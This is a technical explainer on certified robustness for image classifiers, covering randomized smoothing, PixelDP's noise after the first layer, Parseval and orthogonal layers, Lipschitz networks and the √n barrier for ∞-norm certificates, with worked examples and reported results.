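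Other noise distributions can do better still against 1-norm attacks. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) reports certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 more than 30% above the previous best at radii of 1.5 and over. Changing the distribution can help much less against ∞-norm attacks. The same paper shows that current methods which add noise to the input and use only the resulting label probabilities can't certify useful accuracy beyond a radius of order 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs. The same factor √n is the largest possible ratio of a vector's 2-norm to its ∞-norm.

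### Estimating the average scores

All these certificates assume that we know the average scores, but nobody can calculate them exactly for a deep network. PixelDP estimates them by running the network many times with fresh noise and averaging the results. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a margin of error. For k labels and N runs, all the true averages lie within

√(ln(2k/(1 − η))/(2N))

of the estimates with probability at least η. To stay safe, PixelDP subtracts the margin from the top label's score and adds it to the others before checking the certification condition.

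The margin can make the condition much harder to meet when there are few runs. With two labels and η = 95%, 300 runs give a margin of 0.085, so the estimated top score has to exceed 0.988 rather than the 0.903 required without a margin. The threshold falls to 0.950 with 1,000 runs and 0.918 with 10,000. Lecuyer and colleagues found that certifying a prediction typically took about 300 runs, or 0.42 seconds, compared with 0.01 seconds for one run. For a prediction without a certificate, 25 runs were enough.

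The number of votes for a label follows a binomial distribution, so counting votes allows a tighter margin, the Clopper–Pearson interval. Lecuyer and colleagues also tried this and got higher certified accuracy, partly because votes push the averages further apart, but the network was slightly less accurate under actual attacks.

Cohen and colleagues use votes throughout. Their procedure guesses the top label from 100 runs, then uses 100,000 new runs to find a lower bound on its share of the votes. It assigns all the remaining probability to a single runner-up, and abstains if the lower bound is not above one half. Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet.

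The number of runs limits the certified radius even for a perfect network. If all N runs return the same label, the lower bound on that label's share is α^(1/N), where α is the permitted failure probability. With α = 0.001, the certified radius is at most 2.0σ/Δ for 300 runs and 3.8σ/Δ for 100,000 runs.

The failure probability of a certificate is 1 − η for PixelDP and α for Cohen and colleagues, and more runs can make it as small as desired. It is unrelated to the δ of differential privacy, which is also often described as a failure probability. The certification condition already allows for the largest effect δ can have on an average score, so the certificate would be certain if the averages were exact. According to Lecuyer and colleagues, an attacker can improve the odds of a false certificate only by submitting the same attack many times or by controlling the random noise.

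The guarantee also applies to the true averages, not to any particular set of runs. A perturbation just inside the certified radius can leave the top label with barely more than half the votes. The prediction is still correct on average, but a procedure that abstains when the vote is close will often give no answer, so an attacker can prevent a prediction without changing the top label.

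## Training the first layer to be less sensitive

PixelDP adds noise during training as well as at prediction time. The certificate doesn't require this, but Lecuyer and colleagues found that without noise in training, certified accuracy was close to zero. If the noise has a fixed size, however, training can reduce the loss most easily by enlarging the weights applied before the noise is added. Multiplying W by 10 makes the layer's output ten times as large, so the same noise hardly disturbs it.

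The larger weights also amplify an attacker's change ten times as much. If PixelDP sets the noise for Δ = 1 and training raises Δ to 10, a certificate that still uses Δ = 1 will state a radius of 0.1 for a prediction that is safe only up to 0.01. Using the new value makes the certificate correct but nearly useless. Adding noise to the image itself avoids the problem, because no weights come before the noise. For noise anywhere else, Lecuyer and colleagues hold the sensitivity constant during training and leave the layers after the noise unchanged.

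### Normalising columns and rows

For 1-norm attacks, the operator norm is the largest norm of any column, so PixelDP normalises the columns. The columns of the example matrix, (1, 3) and (2, −1), have 1-norms 4 and 3. Dividing each column by its norm gives (0.25, 0.75) and (0.67, −0.33), which makes the 1→1 norm 1. With Gaussian noise, PixelDP instead divides the columns by their Euclidean lengths, √10 and √5, which makes the 1→2 norm 1.

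Shrinking only the columns whose norm exceeds 1 would be enough. Scaling every column to norm 1 forces a fully connected layer to give a corner pixel as much total weight as a central one, and forces a convolution to give red, green and blue equal total weight.

For ∞-norm attacks, PixelDP normalises the rows. The example matrix then has rows (1/3, 2/3) and (3/4, −1/4), and its ∞→∞ norm is 1. But the amount of Gaussian noise required depends on the ∞→2 norm, which PixelDP bounds by multiplying the ∞→∞ norm by √m, where m is the number of outputs. Here the bound is √2 ≈ 1.414. The true ∞→2 norm is 1.118, attained by the input change (1, 1), so using the bound adds 26% more noise than necessary.

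Normalising a layer's rows or columns doesn't control its spectral norm. *Parseval Networks* (Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2017) makes this point for rows. For example, a layer with two identical rows (0.6, 0.8), each of length 1, turns the input change (0.6, 0.8) into (1, 1), so its spectral norm is √2. With 100 such rows, the norm would be 10.

### The Parseval step

To control the spectral norm, Cisse and colleagues push all the singular values towards 1, and PixelDP uses their method against 2-norm attacks. After each ordinary training update, it replaces W with

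(1 + β)W − βWWᵀW,

where β is a small positive number. Up to a constant factor, this is one gradient step on a penalty, the sum of the squared entries of WᵀW − I, where I is the identity matrix. The penalty is zero exactly when the columns of W are orthonormal. For a matrix with more columns than rows, the same step pushes the rows towards being orthonormal.

The matrix WWᵀW has the same singular directions as W, and its singular values are the cubes of W's. A singular value s therefore becomes

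(1 + β)s − βs³ = s + βs(1 − s²),

so values above 1 fall and values below 1 rise. With β = 0.5, the value 1.2 becomes 1.8 − 0.864 = 0.936, and 0.8 becomes 1.2 − 0.256 = 0.944. More steps bring both close to 1 very quickly:

| Steps | Starting at 1.2 | Starting at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.936 | 0.944 |
| 2 | 0.9940 | 0.9954 |
| 3 | 0.99995 | 0.99997 |

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) observes that the Parseval step with β = 0.5 is the simplest form of Björck orthogonalisation, a 1971 algorithm for finding the nearest orthogonal matrix. Repeating the step can diverge if the matrix's initial singular values are too large. The example matrix has a singular value of 3.193, which one step turns into −11.5. Dividing the matrix by its spectral norm first prevents this, and the steps then converge to the matrix with rows (0.371, 0.928) and (0.928, −0.371).

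In training, β is far smaller. Cisse and colleagues take one step after each update, with β = 0.0003 on the CIFAR datasets and 0.0001 on SVHN. In large fully connected layers, they apply the step to a new random 30% of the rows each time. With β = 0.0003, one step on all the rows lowers a singular value of 1.2 only to 1.19984. If nothing else changed the weights, the singular value would reach 1.01 after about 4,600 steps, or about 12 passes through the CIFAR-10 training images in batches of 128.

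Meanwhile, the ordinary updates tend to push the singular values up, because larger weights make the noise matter less. If each update raised the largest value by 0.0001, that value would settle at about 1.14, where the two effects balance. A certificate that assumed a norm of 1 would then overstate every radius by 14%.

### Measuring the norm after training

Cisse and colleagues checked their method by plotting the singular values of two layers of a fully connected network, and found them tightly concentrated around 1. This is good evidence that the step regularises the weights. But a certificate depends on the largest singular value, which is hard to read off a histogram. Lecuyer and colleagues state that the sensitivity of their first layers is at most 1, but report no measured norms.

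Measuring the norm once after training solves the problem without retraining. If the norm is at most 1.14, dividing every radius by 1.14 makes the certificates valid. The measurement has to be of the layer with its actual stride and padding, not of the reshaped kernel. It also has to give an upper bound, which is why Brau and colleagues prefer Gram iteration to power iteration.

Errors of this kind occur in published code. Brau and colleagues describe how Tobler and co-authors audited the reference code for GloRo, a method for training networks with certified radii. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of the MNIST test digits at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that radius.

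### Does lower sensitivity mean less noise?

A less sensitive layer needs less noise, which *From Approximation to Emergence* presents as a benefit for accuracy. But shrinking the weights doesn't help by itself. Halving W and its biases halves the signal, the sensitivity and the required noise, so the noisy output is exactly half of what it was. Doubling the next layer's weights then makes every noisy run give the same answer as before, so the accuracy and the certified radii don't change.

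Halving W while keeping the noise the same doubles the certified radius for a given share of the votes. It also makes the noise twice as large relative to the signal, so the top class will usually get a smaller share of the votes. Doubling the noise in the original network has the same effect.

A better layer is one that keeps more of the difference between classes relative to its worst-case amplification. Suppose that typical images of two classes differ by d, and that the rest of the network votes for the class whose clean output is nearer to the noisy one. The two clean outputs are a Euclidean distance |Wd| apart, so with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, a typical image gets the share Φ(|Wd|/(2σ)) of the votes for its own class. Putting this share into the radius formula for two labels, σ·Φ⁻¹(a)/Δ, gives

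certified radius = |Wd|/(2Δ).

The noise level and the scale of W both cancel, so multiplying W by a constant leaves the radius unchanged. For 2-norm attacks on the example matrix, classes that differ by d = (1, 0) get a radius of 3.162/(2 × 3.193) ≈ 0.495, and classes that differ by (0, 1) get 0.350. The radius can't exceed 0.5, half the distance between the two images, because |Wd| is at most Δ times |d|. The orthogonal version of the matrix reaches 0.5 in every direction, which makes the radius 43% larger for classes that differ in the second input.

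This also explains why holding Δ fixed during training can help, even though rescaling a trained layer can't. With Δ fixed, training can't make the noise unimportant by enlarging all the weights together, so the layer has to amplify the differences between classes more than other changes in the input.

Cisse and colleagues found signs that their constraint preserves more of the signal. In the first layer of a fully connected network, 99% of the variation in the activations was spread over 89.0% of the available dimensions, compared with 72.6% after ordinary training. In the fourth layer, it was spread over 56.0% with the constraint and 0.5% after ordinary training. But variation across more dimensions does not necessarily mean more information about the class.

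Their robustness results are mixed. On CIFAR-10, they attacked with perturbations about one hundredth of the image's length. A network that had orthogonality constraints and averaged its branches instead of adding them kept 81.76% accuracy, compared with 76.62% for an ordinary network. With the orthogonality constraints alone, accuracy was 78.79%, but under the strongest attack tested it was 61.38%, below the ordinary network's 67.21%. All the attacks were single-step, so the results don't establish a lower bound on robustness. The constraints also covered the whole network, not only its first layer.

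### PixelDP's results against 2-norm attacks

Lecuyer and colleagues applied the Parseval step to the first convolution, added fixed Gaussian noise after it, and left the later layers unconstrained. They used a 28-layer wide residual network for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN.

For ImageNet, they avoided retraining the large Inception-v3 classifier from scratch. They trained a small auto-encoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, with noise added after its first convolution. They then placed it in front of the classifier and fine-tuned the combination for 20,000 steps, keeping the auto-encoder's weights fixed. The same guarantee holds for the classifier's output, because the classifier receives only the auto-encoder's noisy output.

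A larger construction size L means more noise. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.05 throughout, the accuracy without any attack was:

| Network | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 99.2% | 96.3% | 95.5% | 78.6% | 77.5% |
| L = 0.03 | 99.1% | 96.1% | 93.3% | 73.4% | – |
| L = 0.1 | 99.1% | 93.1% | 87.0% | 62.4% | 68.3% |
| L = 0.3 | 98.2% | 79.6% | 70.9% | 44.3% | 57.7% |
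| L = 1.0 | 11% | 28.2% | 44.3% | 22.1% | 37.7% |

The paper's text gives 37.7% for CIFAR-10 at L = 1.0, but its table lists that figure for ImageNet. On MNIST, the network built for L = 1.0 does no better than guessing at random among the ten digits.

The ImageNet network built for L = 0.1 had a certified accuracy of 59% at a 2-norm radius of 0.09, and the one built for L = 0.3 had 40% at radius 0.2. To the authors' knowledge, no earlier defence had certified accuracy under 2-norm attacks on a dataset this large. A radius of 0.09 is small, though. It lets an attacker change one colour value by about 23 steps on the 8-bit scale, or every value equally by only a twentieth of a step.

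The networks resisted actual attacks much larger than the certified sizes. Under an attack of size 0.5, the undefended ImageNet classifier's accuracy fell to 11%, while that of the network built for L = 0.1 stayed above 60%.

The certified figures are valid only if the first layer has a spectral norm of at most 1. On ImageNet, that layer has 10×10 kernels with stride 2, so each pixel can lie in as many as 25 patches. If the Parseval step acted on the reshaped kernel without a correcting factor, the true norm could be as high as 5. With a norm of 5, the 59% figure would apply at a radius of 0.018.

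These results don't isolate the effect of constraining the sensitivity, because the undefended networks had neither the constraint nor the noise. Yan and colleagues' comparison of a loose bound with an exact one doesn't isolate it either, since it changed how strong the noise was relative to the signal. An ablation would train the same network several times under each of these conditions, with the same ratio of noise to measured sensitivity:

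- the Parseval step on the first layer;
- division of the first layer by its exact spectral norm after every update;
- free weights, with the noise rising and falling with the measured norm;
- a random orthogonal first layer that training never changes.

Comparing the first two would show whether equalising the singular values helps more than fixing only the largest. The rescaling argument implies that the second and third should perform about equally, so a large gap between them would have to come from training. The last would show whether the first layer needs to be trained at all. A separate network with the Parseval step but no noise would show how much the constraint alone reduces accuracy.

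### Penalties, spectral normalisation and orthogonal layers

The Parseval step is a penalty method, which moves the weights towards the constraint but doesn't guarantee that they meet it. It adds little computation, and Cisse and colleagues found the amount negligible in convolutional networks.

Spectral normalisation, which Miyato and co-authors introduced in 2018, divides W by an estimate of its spectral norm every time the network uses the layer. This sets the largest singular value to about 1 and leaves the ratios between the singular values unchanged. The estimate usually comes from power iteration, so the spectral norm of the rescaled matrix can be slightly above 1.

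Other methods guarantee the bound by construction. One of them, AOL (2022), follows from the dual certificate for the ∞→2 norm whose weight yⱼ is the sum of the absolute values in row j of WᵀW. Dividing each column j of W by √yⱼ gives a matrix with spectral norm at most 1. For the example matrix, y = (11, 6). The radii in the last two columns are |Wd|/(2Δ) for classes that differ in the first or the second input:

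| Method | Singular values | d = (1, 0) | d = (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.193, 2.193 | 0.495 | 0.350 |
| Spectral normalisation | 1, 0.687 | 0.495 | 0.350 |
| AOL | 1, 0.862 | 0.477 | 0.456 |
| Orthogonal layer | 1, 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

AOL brings the singular values closer together with a single pass over WᵀW, but it reduces the radius slightly for classes that differ in the first input.

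Exactly orthogonal layers compute W from free parameters θ with a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix. One such formula is the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ. For two inputs, θ − θᵀ has rows (0, −t) and (t, 0) for some number t, and its exponential is a rotation by the angle t. W therefore stays orthogonal whatever value training gives t. However, the formula can't produce every orthogonal matrix. The orthogonal version of the example matrix is a reflection, and the formula gives only rotations for two inputs. This doesn't limit the network here, because the next layer can flip the sign of one output.

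Brau and colleagues also list a newer formula that gives reflections directly, I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ, from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025). With the single column θ = (0.56, −0.83), the formula gives the orthogonal version of the example matrix.

Convolutions are harder, because making the reshaped kernel orthogonal isn't enough. Some methods apply the formula to the small matrix at each frequency, which requires two Fourier transforms per layer even at prediction time. Others build an orthogonal convolution from smaller pieces. The software library *Orthogonium* (2026) has reduced the slowdown from orthogonal layers to about 10% relative to ordinary convolutions on ImageNet.

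Most current research applies these constraints to every layer and uses no noise. If the whole network has a 2-norm Lipschitz constant of at most K, the gap between its top two scores shrinks by at most √2·K per unit of input change. The certified radius is therefore the gap divided by √2·K, which can be computed with a single run of the network. The rescaling argument applies here too, since doubling all the scores doubles both the gap and K.

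A large gap alone is therefore weak evidence of robustness. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary network has a gap of 10.2 on a CIFAR-10 image, but the gap falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. On the same image, a network with K = 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24.

Orthogonal layers make the product of the layers' norms a much better bound on the network's sensitivity, because each layer preserves lengths in every direction. ReLUs don't preserve lengths, since they set negative values to zero. According to *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025), the bound becomes exact with MaxMin, an activation that sorts its inputs in pairs and so discards nothing.

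The same paper lists earlier results on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255 ≈ 0.14. A network of orthogonal convolutions with 27 million parameters had an ordinary accuracy of 78.0% and a certified accuracy of 62.7%. A network with 236 million parameters and looser layers, which can shrink a signal but never enlarge it, had an ordinary accuracy of 78.5% and a certified accuracy of 64.4%. PixelDP had a higher ordinary accuracy of 87.0% and a certified accuracy of about 60% at a radius of 0.1, but it used a weaker analysis than the one now available for the same noise.

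These methods now work with much larger networks. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) train models with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet. They update the weights within the set of orthogonal matrices and replace convolutions with shifts of the image. Their certified accuracy at radius 1 is up to 8% higher than that of earlier networks of this type. Hu and colleagues also use low-precision arithmetic to save time, but Brau and colleagues caution that the bound then depends on rounding errors throughout the computation.

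More training data also helps. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy.

None of these results shows which constraint works best on a single layer followed by noise. Computation time matters less there, since only one layer needs the constraint. Spectral normalisation with a final measurement is enough for a valid certificate. An orthogonal layer also preserves the differences between classes, so it is the better default when the designer doesn't know which directions matter.

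### Lipschitz networks with Gaussian noise

Gaussian noise gives a network a known Lipschitz constant too. If the noise is added after the first layer and a label gets a share a of the votes, then Φ⁻¹(a) changes by at most Δ/σ per unit of input change, however irregular the later layers are. Brau and colleagues show this for noise on the input, where Δ = 1, and derive Cohen and colleagues' radius from it. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names noise and Lipschitz networks as the two leading approaches to 2-norm certification.

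The main practical difference is the amount of computation. A noisy network needs many runs where a Lipschitz network needs one, but only the layers before the noise have to be constrained, rather than every layer. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), which covers networks that label every pixel of an image, noise-based certification matched a Lipschitz network only when it took about 600 times as long per image.

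Combining noise with a bound on the network's Lipschitz constant can improve the certificate. Cohen and colleagues' radius is calculated for the worst case, a network whose score jumps from 0 to 1 at a boundary, and a bounded Lipschitz constant rules out such a jump. With noise of σ = 0.25, the average score of the jumping network can change by up to 1.60 per unit of change at the noisy layer. If the score itself changes by at most 1 per unit, the average changes by at most 0.95. The constraint can also make the scores less decisive, which lowers the top label's average, so the certified radius doesn't necessarily grow.

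Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, derive a certified radius that uses the Lipschitz constant of the network that receives the noisy inputs. They argue that training with noise already makes networks smoother near real images, which would help explain why smoothed networks resist attacks better than their certificates guarantee. Using this smoothness in a certificate requires a proven bound on it.

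Delattre and colleagues also tighten the bounds obtained when estimating many labels at once, by grouping the unlikely labels together. To bound all 1,000 ImageNet labels, a standard method divides the permitted failure probability by 1,000. If all 300 runs agree and the total failure probability is 0.001, this method gives a lower bound of 0.955 on the top label's share. With three groups, the same runs give a lower bound of 0.974, which increases the certified radius whether or not the network has a Lipschitz bound.

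A small Lipschitz constant can also reduce the number of runs. *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* (2023) relates the variance of the noisy scores to the network's Lipschitz constant and the gap between its scores. If a score changes by at most K per unit of change at the noisy layer, its variance is at most K²σ². This bound is 0.01 when K = 1 and σ = 0.1, whereas the variance of a score between 0 and 1 can otherwise be as high as 0.25. With an error margin that accounts for the variance, the same precision can then require up to 25 times fewer runs. Hoeffding's inequality ignores the variance, so smoother scores don't reduce the number of runs for a certificate that uses it.

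## Noise after the first layer compared with noise on the input

A designer can add the noise to the image or at any later point in the network. Lecuyer and colleagues describe four placements:

| Placement | Sensitivity before the noise | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| On the image | 1, for 1→1 and 2→2 | Nothing to compute |
| After the first layer | The operator norm of W | Many networks begin with a linear layer, whose norm is often easy to compute |
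| Deeper in the network | The product of the layers' sensitivities | Possible, but the bound gets looser with each layer |
| Inside a separate auto-encoder | The norm of the auto-encoder's first layer | The auto-encoder is small, quick to train, and works in front of an existing classifier |

They give no reason to add noise after the first layer rather than to the image. In all the 1-norm and 2-norm networks they tested, the noise follows a first convolution, either the classifier's own or the auto-encoder's, so their experiments don't compare the two placements. Training can't weaken noise on the image, so adding it after the first layer would need some advantage to make up for that.

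### Simulating the noisy layer

For Gaussian noise and 2-norm attacks, it offers no extra information. Suppose W has spectral norm at most 1, and start from the noisy image x + σZ, where Z is a list of independent standard normal numbers. Three steps turn it into the noisy layer output:

1. Apply W, which gives Wx + σWZ. The noise now has covariance σ²WWᵀ (the matrix of average products of its entries).
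2. Add independent Gaussian noise with covariance σ²(I − WWᵀ). Such noise exists because no eigenvalue of WWᵀ exceeds 1, so I − WWᵀ is positive semidefinite.
3. The two covariances add up to σ²I, so the result has exactly the same distribution as Wx plus fresh noise of standard deviation σ.

A network that receives noisy images can therefore do whatever the rest of a network does with the noisy layer output. Every label gets the same share of the votes, and the certified radius is the same. The network that receives noisy images can also skip step 2, which only adds noise. So the best network for noisy images is at least as good as the best network with noise after the first layer. If W has some other spectral norm Δ, the same steps work from an image with noise σ/Δ and give the same radius.

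Dividing the example matrix by its spectral norm gives singular values of 1 and 0.687. Step 2 then adds noise of 0.727σ in one output direction and none in the other. The result is equivalent to image noise of σ along (0.98, −0.19) and 1.46σ along (0.19, 0.98). The extra noise in the second direction does not lengthen the certified radius, which depends on the direction with the least noise.

If W has orthonormal columns, the network can also recover the noisy image from the noisy layer. Since WᵀW = I, multiplying the layer's output by Wᵀ gives x + σWᵀZ, and the entries of WᵀZ are again independent standard normal numbers. Adding noise to the image therefore gives the network the same information as adding it after the layer. If W has orthonormal rows but fewer outputs than inputs, the noisy layer is the noisy image with some directions removed.

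The argument depends on W being linear. Suppose two classes of 784-pixel images lie on spheres of radius 10 and 11 around the origin, and g(x) is the Euclidean length of x, which has sensitivity 1. With noise of σ = 1 added to g(x), a threshold halfway between the two lengths classifies 69% of images correctly. With the same noise added to every pixel instead, the noisy images have lengths of about 29.7 and 30.1, and the best threshold classifies only about 59% correctly. Noise deeper in a network can therefore work better than noise on the image if the layers before it have a tight sensitivity bound. Lecuyer and colleagues advised against adding noise deeper in the network because such a bound is difficult to obtain.

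### Practical advantages

Placing the noise after the first layer saves some computation. The network computes Wx once and adds fresh noise to it for each of the 300 or more runs, whereas noise on the image requires a new pass through the first layer every time. The saving is small in a deep network because one layer is a small part of the total computation.

The auto-encoder saves much more work, but the saving doesn't depend on where the noise enters. An auto-encoder trained to remove noise from its input images could be placed before the same classifier.

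A well-chosen first layer can also make training easier. The simulation shows only that a good network for noisy images exists, and training may not find it. Awasthi and colleagues tested a fixed linear layer that projects each colour channel onto 200 principal components, the directions in which the training images vary most. They added noise only inside that subspace and proved that this is equivalent to adding noise to the whole image and then projecting, so an ordinary network could in principle have learned the same function.

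The projection allows noise with a larger standard deviation σ. The noise has a length of about σ√n in n dimensions, but only about σ√r inside an r-dimensional subspace. With r = 200 and n = 1,024, σ can be 2.26 times as large for the same length. In practice, half of this factor worked best, so σ was only 13% higher than in the comparison method by Salman and co-authors, which trains on attacked noisy images without a projection.

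On CIFAR-10, networks with and without the projection could both reach a certified accuracy of 35% at a 2-norm radius of 1. When they did, their ordinary accuracy was about 65% with the projection and about 50% without it. At very small radii, the network without the projection did better, because the projection discards a little of the signal. The projection adds no information, so the improvement at radius 1 must come from easier training, perhaps helped by the change in noise level.

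### Why other norms are different

The simulation works only if the layer's spectral norm is at most 1. Against 1-norm and ∞-norm attacks, a layer with a larger spectral norm can still require no more noise on its output than would be required on the image.

A layer whose single output is the sum of 784 pixels has a 1→2 norm of 1, the same as the image itself. Against a 1-norm attack, Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ therefore gives the same radius whether it is added to the pixels or after the layer. But the noise in the sum has standard deviation 28σ when it is added to the pixels and only σ when it is added after the layer. For a task that depends only on total brightness, adding the noise after the layer is clearly better.

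For ∞-norm attacks, an image with n pixels has sensitivity √n, because the identity matrix has ∞→2 norm √n. Any other layer with orthonormal columns has the same norm, so adding noise after it has no advantage over adding noise to the input. For a two-pixel image, a layer that multiplies the first pixel by 1.34 and the second by 0.45 also has ∞→2 norm √2. But noise of σ after this layer is equivalent to noise of 0.75σ on the first pixel and 2.24σ on the second, for the same certified radius. This helps if the classes differ mainly in the first pixel.

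No invertible layer can reduce the average amount of noise, however. Let μ₁, …, μₙ be the eigenvalues of WᵀW. Noise of σ after the layer is equivalent to image noise with an average variance per pixel of σ²(1/μ₁ + … + 1/μₙ)/n. The squared ∞→2 norm of W is at least μ₁ + … + μₙ, the sum of its squared entries. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

(μ₁ + … + μₙ) × (1/μ₁ + … + 1/μₙ) ≥ n²,

so the average variance is at least σ²n/(∞→2 norm of W)². Equal noise on every pixel has exactly this variance when it gives the same ∞-norm radius. A first layer can therefore only move the noise from directions that matter to directions that don't.

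### The √n barrier

Gaussian noise gives a certified ∞-norm radius proportional to σ/√n, unless the classifier can ignore some directions. Three papers from 2020 show that changing the noise distribution doesn't remove the factor of √n. One of them, *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, shows this for certificates that use only label probabilities.

*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proves a limit on the per-pixel change r that smoothing can certify when the noise is independent and has the same distribution on every pixel. The paper uses a classifier that looks only at the sum of the n pixels. An attacker who moves every pixel by r changes the sum by nr, but independent noise with standard deviation σ on each pixel gives the sum a standard deviation of only √n·σ. The attack therefore outweighs the noise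 when r is much larger than σ/√n.

With two labels and a top share of 99%, Gaussian noise certifies an ∞-norm radius of 2.33σ/√n. Kumar and colleagues proved that no symmetric, continuous noise with independent coordinates can certify more than 7.07σ/√n, so switching to another such distribution could increase the radius by a factor of about 3 at most. Some distributions do far worse, such as uniform noise, whose radius is always below 3.46σ/n. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Kumar and colleagues, the shape of the noise had almost no effect on how often the network classified noisy images correctly, so distributions with smaller radii didn't compensate with higher accuracy.

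Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, allow any distribution, including noise that is correlated between pixels. They ask for noise that protects every possible classifier whenever the top two labels' shares differ by more than some gap t. The noise distribution must then look nearly the same after any permitted attack has shifted it, because otherwise some classifier could detect the shift. For an ∞-norm radius r, they prove that the average noise variance per pixel is at least

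r²n(1 − t)/(800t²).

The standard deviation therefore grows in proportion to √n. Blum and colleagues conclude that the usual procedure of certifying a 2-norm radius with Gaussian noise and dividing it by √n is almost optimal.

But the constant in the bound is small. For r = 8/255, a common attack size, and t = 0.5, the bound requires a standard deviation of only 0.087 on 32×32 colour images, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Gaussian noise needs 2.6, about 30 times as much. On 299×299 colour images, the bound rises to 0.81, which would obscure most of the picture. So the theorem rules out useful ∞-norm certificates of this size for large images, but not for small ones.

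For 2-norm attacks, *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) quotes a bound on the certified radius that also contains 1/√n, and infers that the radius shrinks as images grow. The bound shrinks only if the total length of the noise stays the same. It is 5/√n times the radius of a ball that holds a given share of the noise. With Gaussian noise of a fixed σ per pixel, that ball's radius is about σ√n, so the factors of √n cancel.

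### PixelDP's results against ∞-norm attacks

Because of the factor √n, PixelDP certifies much smaller ∞-norm radii than defences designed for ∞-norm attacks do at the same accuracy. On MNIST, Wong and Kolter had certified 91.6% accuracy at an ∞-norm radius of 0.1, and Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang had certified 65%. To match that radius, PixelDP would need a 2-norm radius of 28 × 0.1 = 2.8. Lecuyer and colleagues report that their network built for L = 0.3 reached 91.6% at a 2-norm radius of 0.19 and 65% at 0.39, which convert to ∞-norm radii of 0.007 and 0.014.

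On SVHN, Wong and Kolter certified 59.3% accuracy at an ∞-norm radius of 0.01. PixelDP would need a 2-norm radius of 0.56 to match this, but it reached a similar accuracy only at a radius of 0.1.

Part of the shortfall comes from PixelDP's loose analysis. For L = 0.3, the noise is heavy (σ ≈ 0.76). The formula of Cohen and colleagues would still certify a 2-norm radius of 2.8, but only if the network predicted the top label in all but about one in 8,500 noisy runs.

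For the MNIST network's stride-2 convolution, a tighter norm for the first layer could increase the radius by a factor of at most 2.22, which would still leave the radius at 65% accuracy below a third of the target.

Under actual ∞-norm attacks, the gap is smaller. Lecuyer and colleagues compared their 2-norm networks with one that Madry and co-authors trained on ∞-norm attacks, which has no certificate, and with Wong and Kolter's:

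| Dataset | Attack size (∞-norm) | PixelDP | Other defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 69% | about 77% (Madry) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.06 | 0% | 22% (Madry) |
| SVHN | 0.015 | 58.8% | 57.1% (Wong and Kolter) |
| SVHN | 0.03 | 22.8% | 32.7% (Wong and Kolter) |

PixelDP does better when only its certified predictions are counted. Lecuyer and colleagues found that, even under ∞-norm attacks, the predictions it had certified for 2-norm attacks were correct more often than the Madry network's predictions.

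### Low-rank projections

The barrier applies to noise that must protect every classifier. If a classifier begins with a projection Π onto an r-dimensional subspace, attacks in the n − r directions that Π removes cannot affect it. If the rest of the network has a certified 2-norm radius of ρ, the whole classifier's ∞-norm radius is at least ρ divided by the ∞→2 norm of Π.

The ∞-to-2 norm of an orthogonal projection Π of rank r on n pixels lies between √r, its Frobenius norm, and √n. Keeping 100 of 784 pixels gives √100 = 10, the smallest possible value for that rank. Replacing every pixel with the image's average brightness gives √784 = 28, even though this projection has rank 1, because it does not shrink a perturbation that raises all the pixels equally.

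A projection that keeps most of a natural image can't gain much against an attacker who changes pixels, because natural images consist largely of brightness and smooth waves. Any projection that preserves overall brightness leaves the perturbation (1, 1, …, 1) unchanged, so the projection's ∞→2 norm over pixels is exactly √n. Leaving out brightness hardly helps, because a projection that preserves a single smooth wave across the image has a norm of about 0.90√n.

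Awasthi and colleagues therefore measure the attack in the cosine basis, on the wave coefficients of each colour channel and not on its pixels. Brightness is then one coefficient out of 1,024 instead of a change to every pixel. For each channel they searched for a rank-200 projection with a small ∞→2 norm, using a heuristic that favours directions concentrated on a few coefficients. Their multiplicative-weights algorithm then certified these upper bounds on the norms:

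| Dataset | Red | Green | Blue | Combined | Without projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 17.45 | 17.51 | 17.39 | 30.22 | 55.42 |
| CIFAR-100 | 17.22 | 17.33 | 17.37 | 29.97 | 55.42 |

The channels don't mix, so the combined norm is the square root of the sum of the squares of the three chann​els' norms. The relative error in reconstructing the images was at most 0.0345. On CIFAR-10, the same 2-norm radius gives an ∞-norm radius 1.83 times as large as without the projection. For example, a 2-norm radius of 0.5 gives 0.0165 instead of 0.0090. Even an ideal projection of the same rank would give a factor of only 2.26, since its norm would be √600 ≈ 24.5.

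Awasthi and colleagues then trained networks with these projections and compared their certified accuracy with that of Salman and co-authors' method. For that method, they divided the 2-norm radius by 55.42. They plot the results as curves and call the improvement significant on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, across a range of training settings. The smaller divisor and the higher 2-norm radii of networks trained with a projection both contribute to the improvement, but the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

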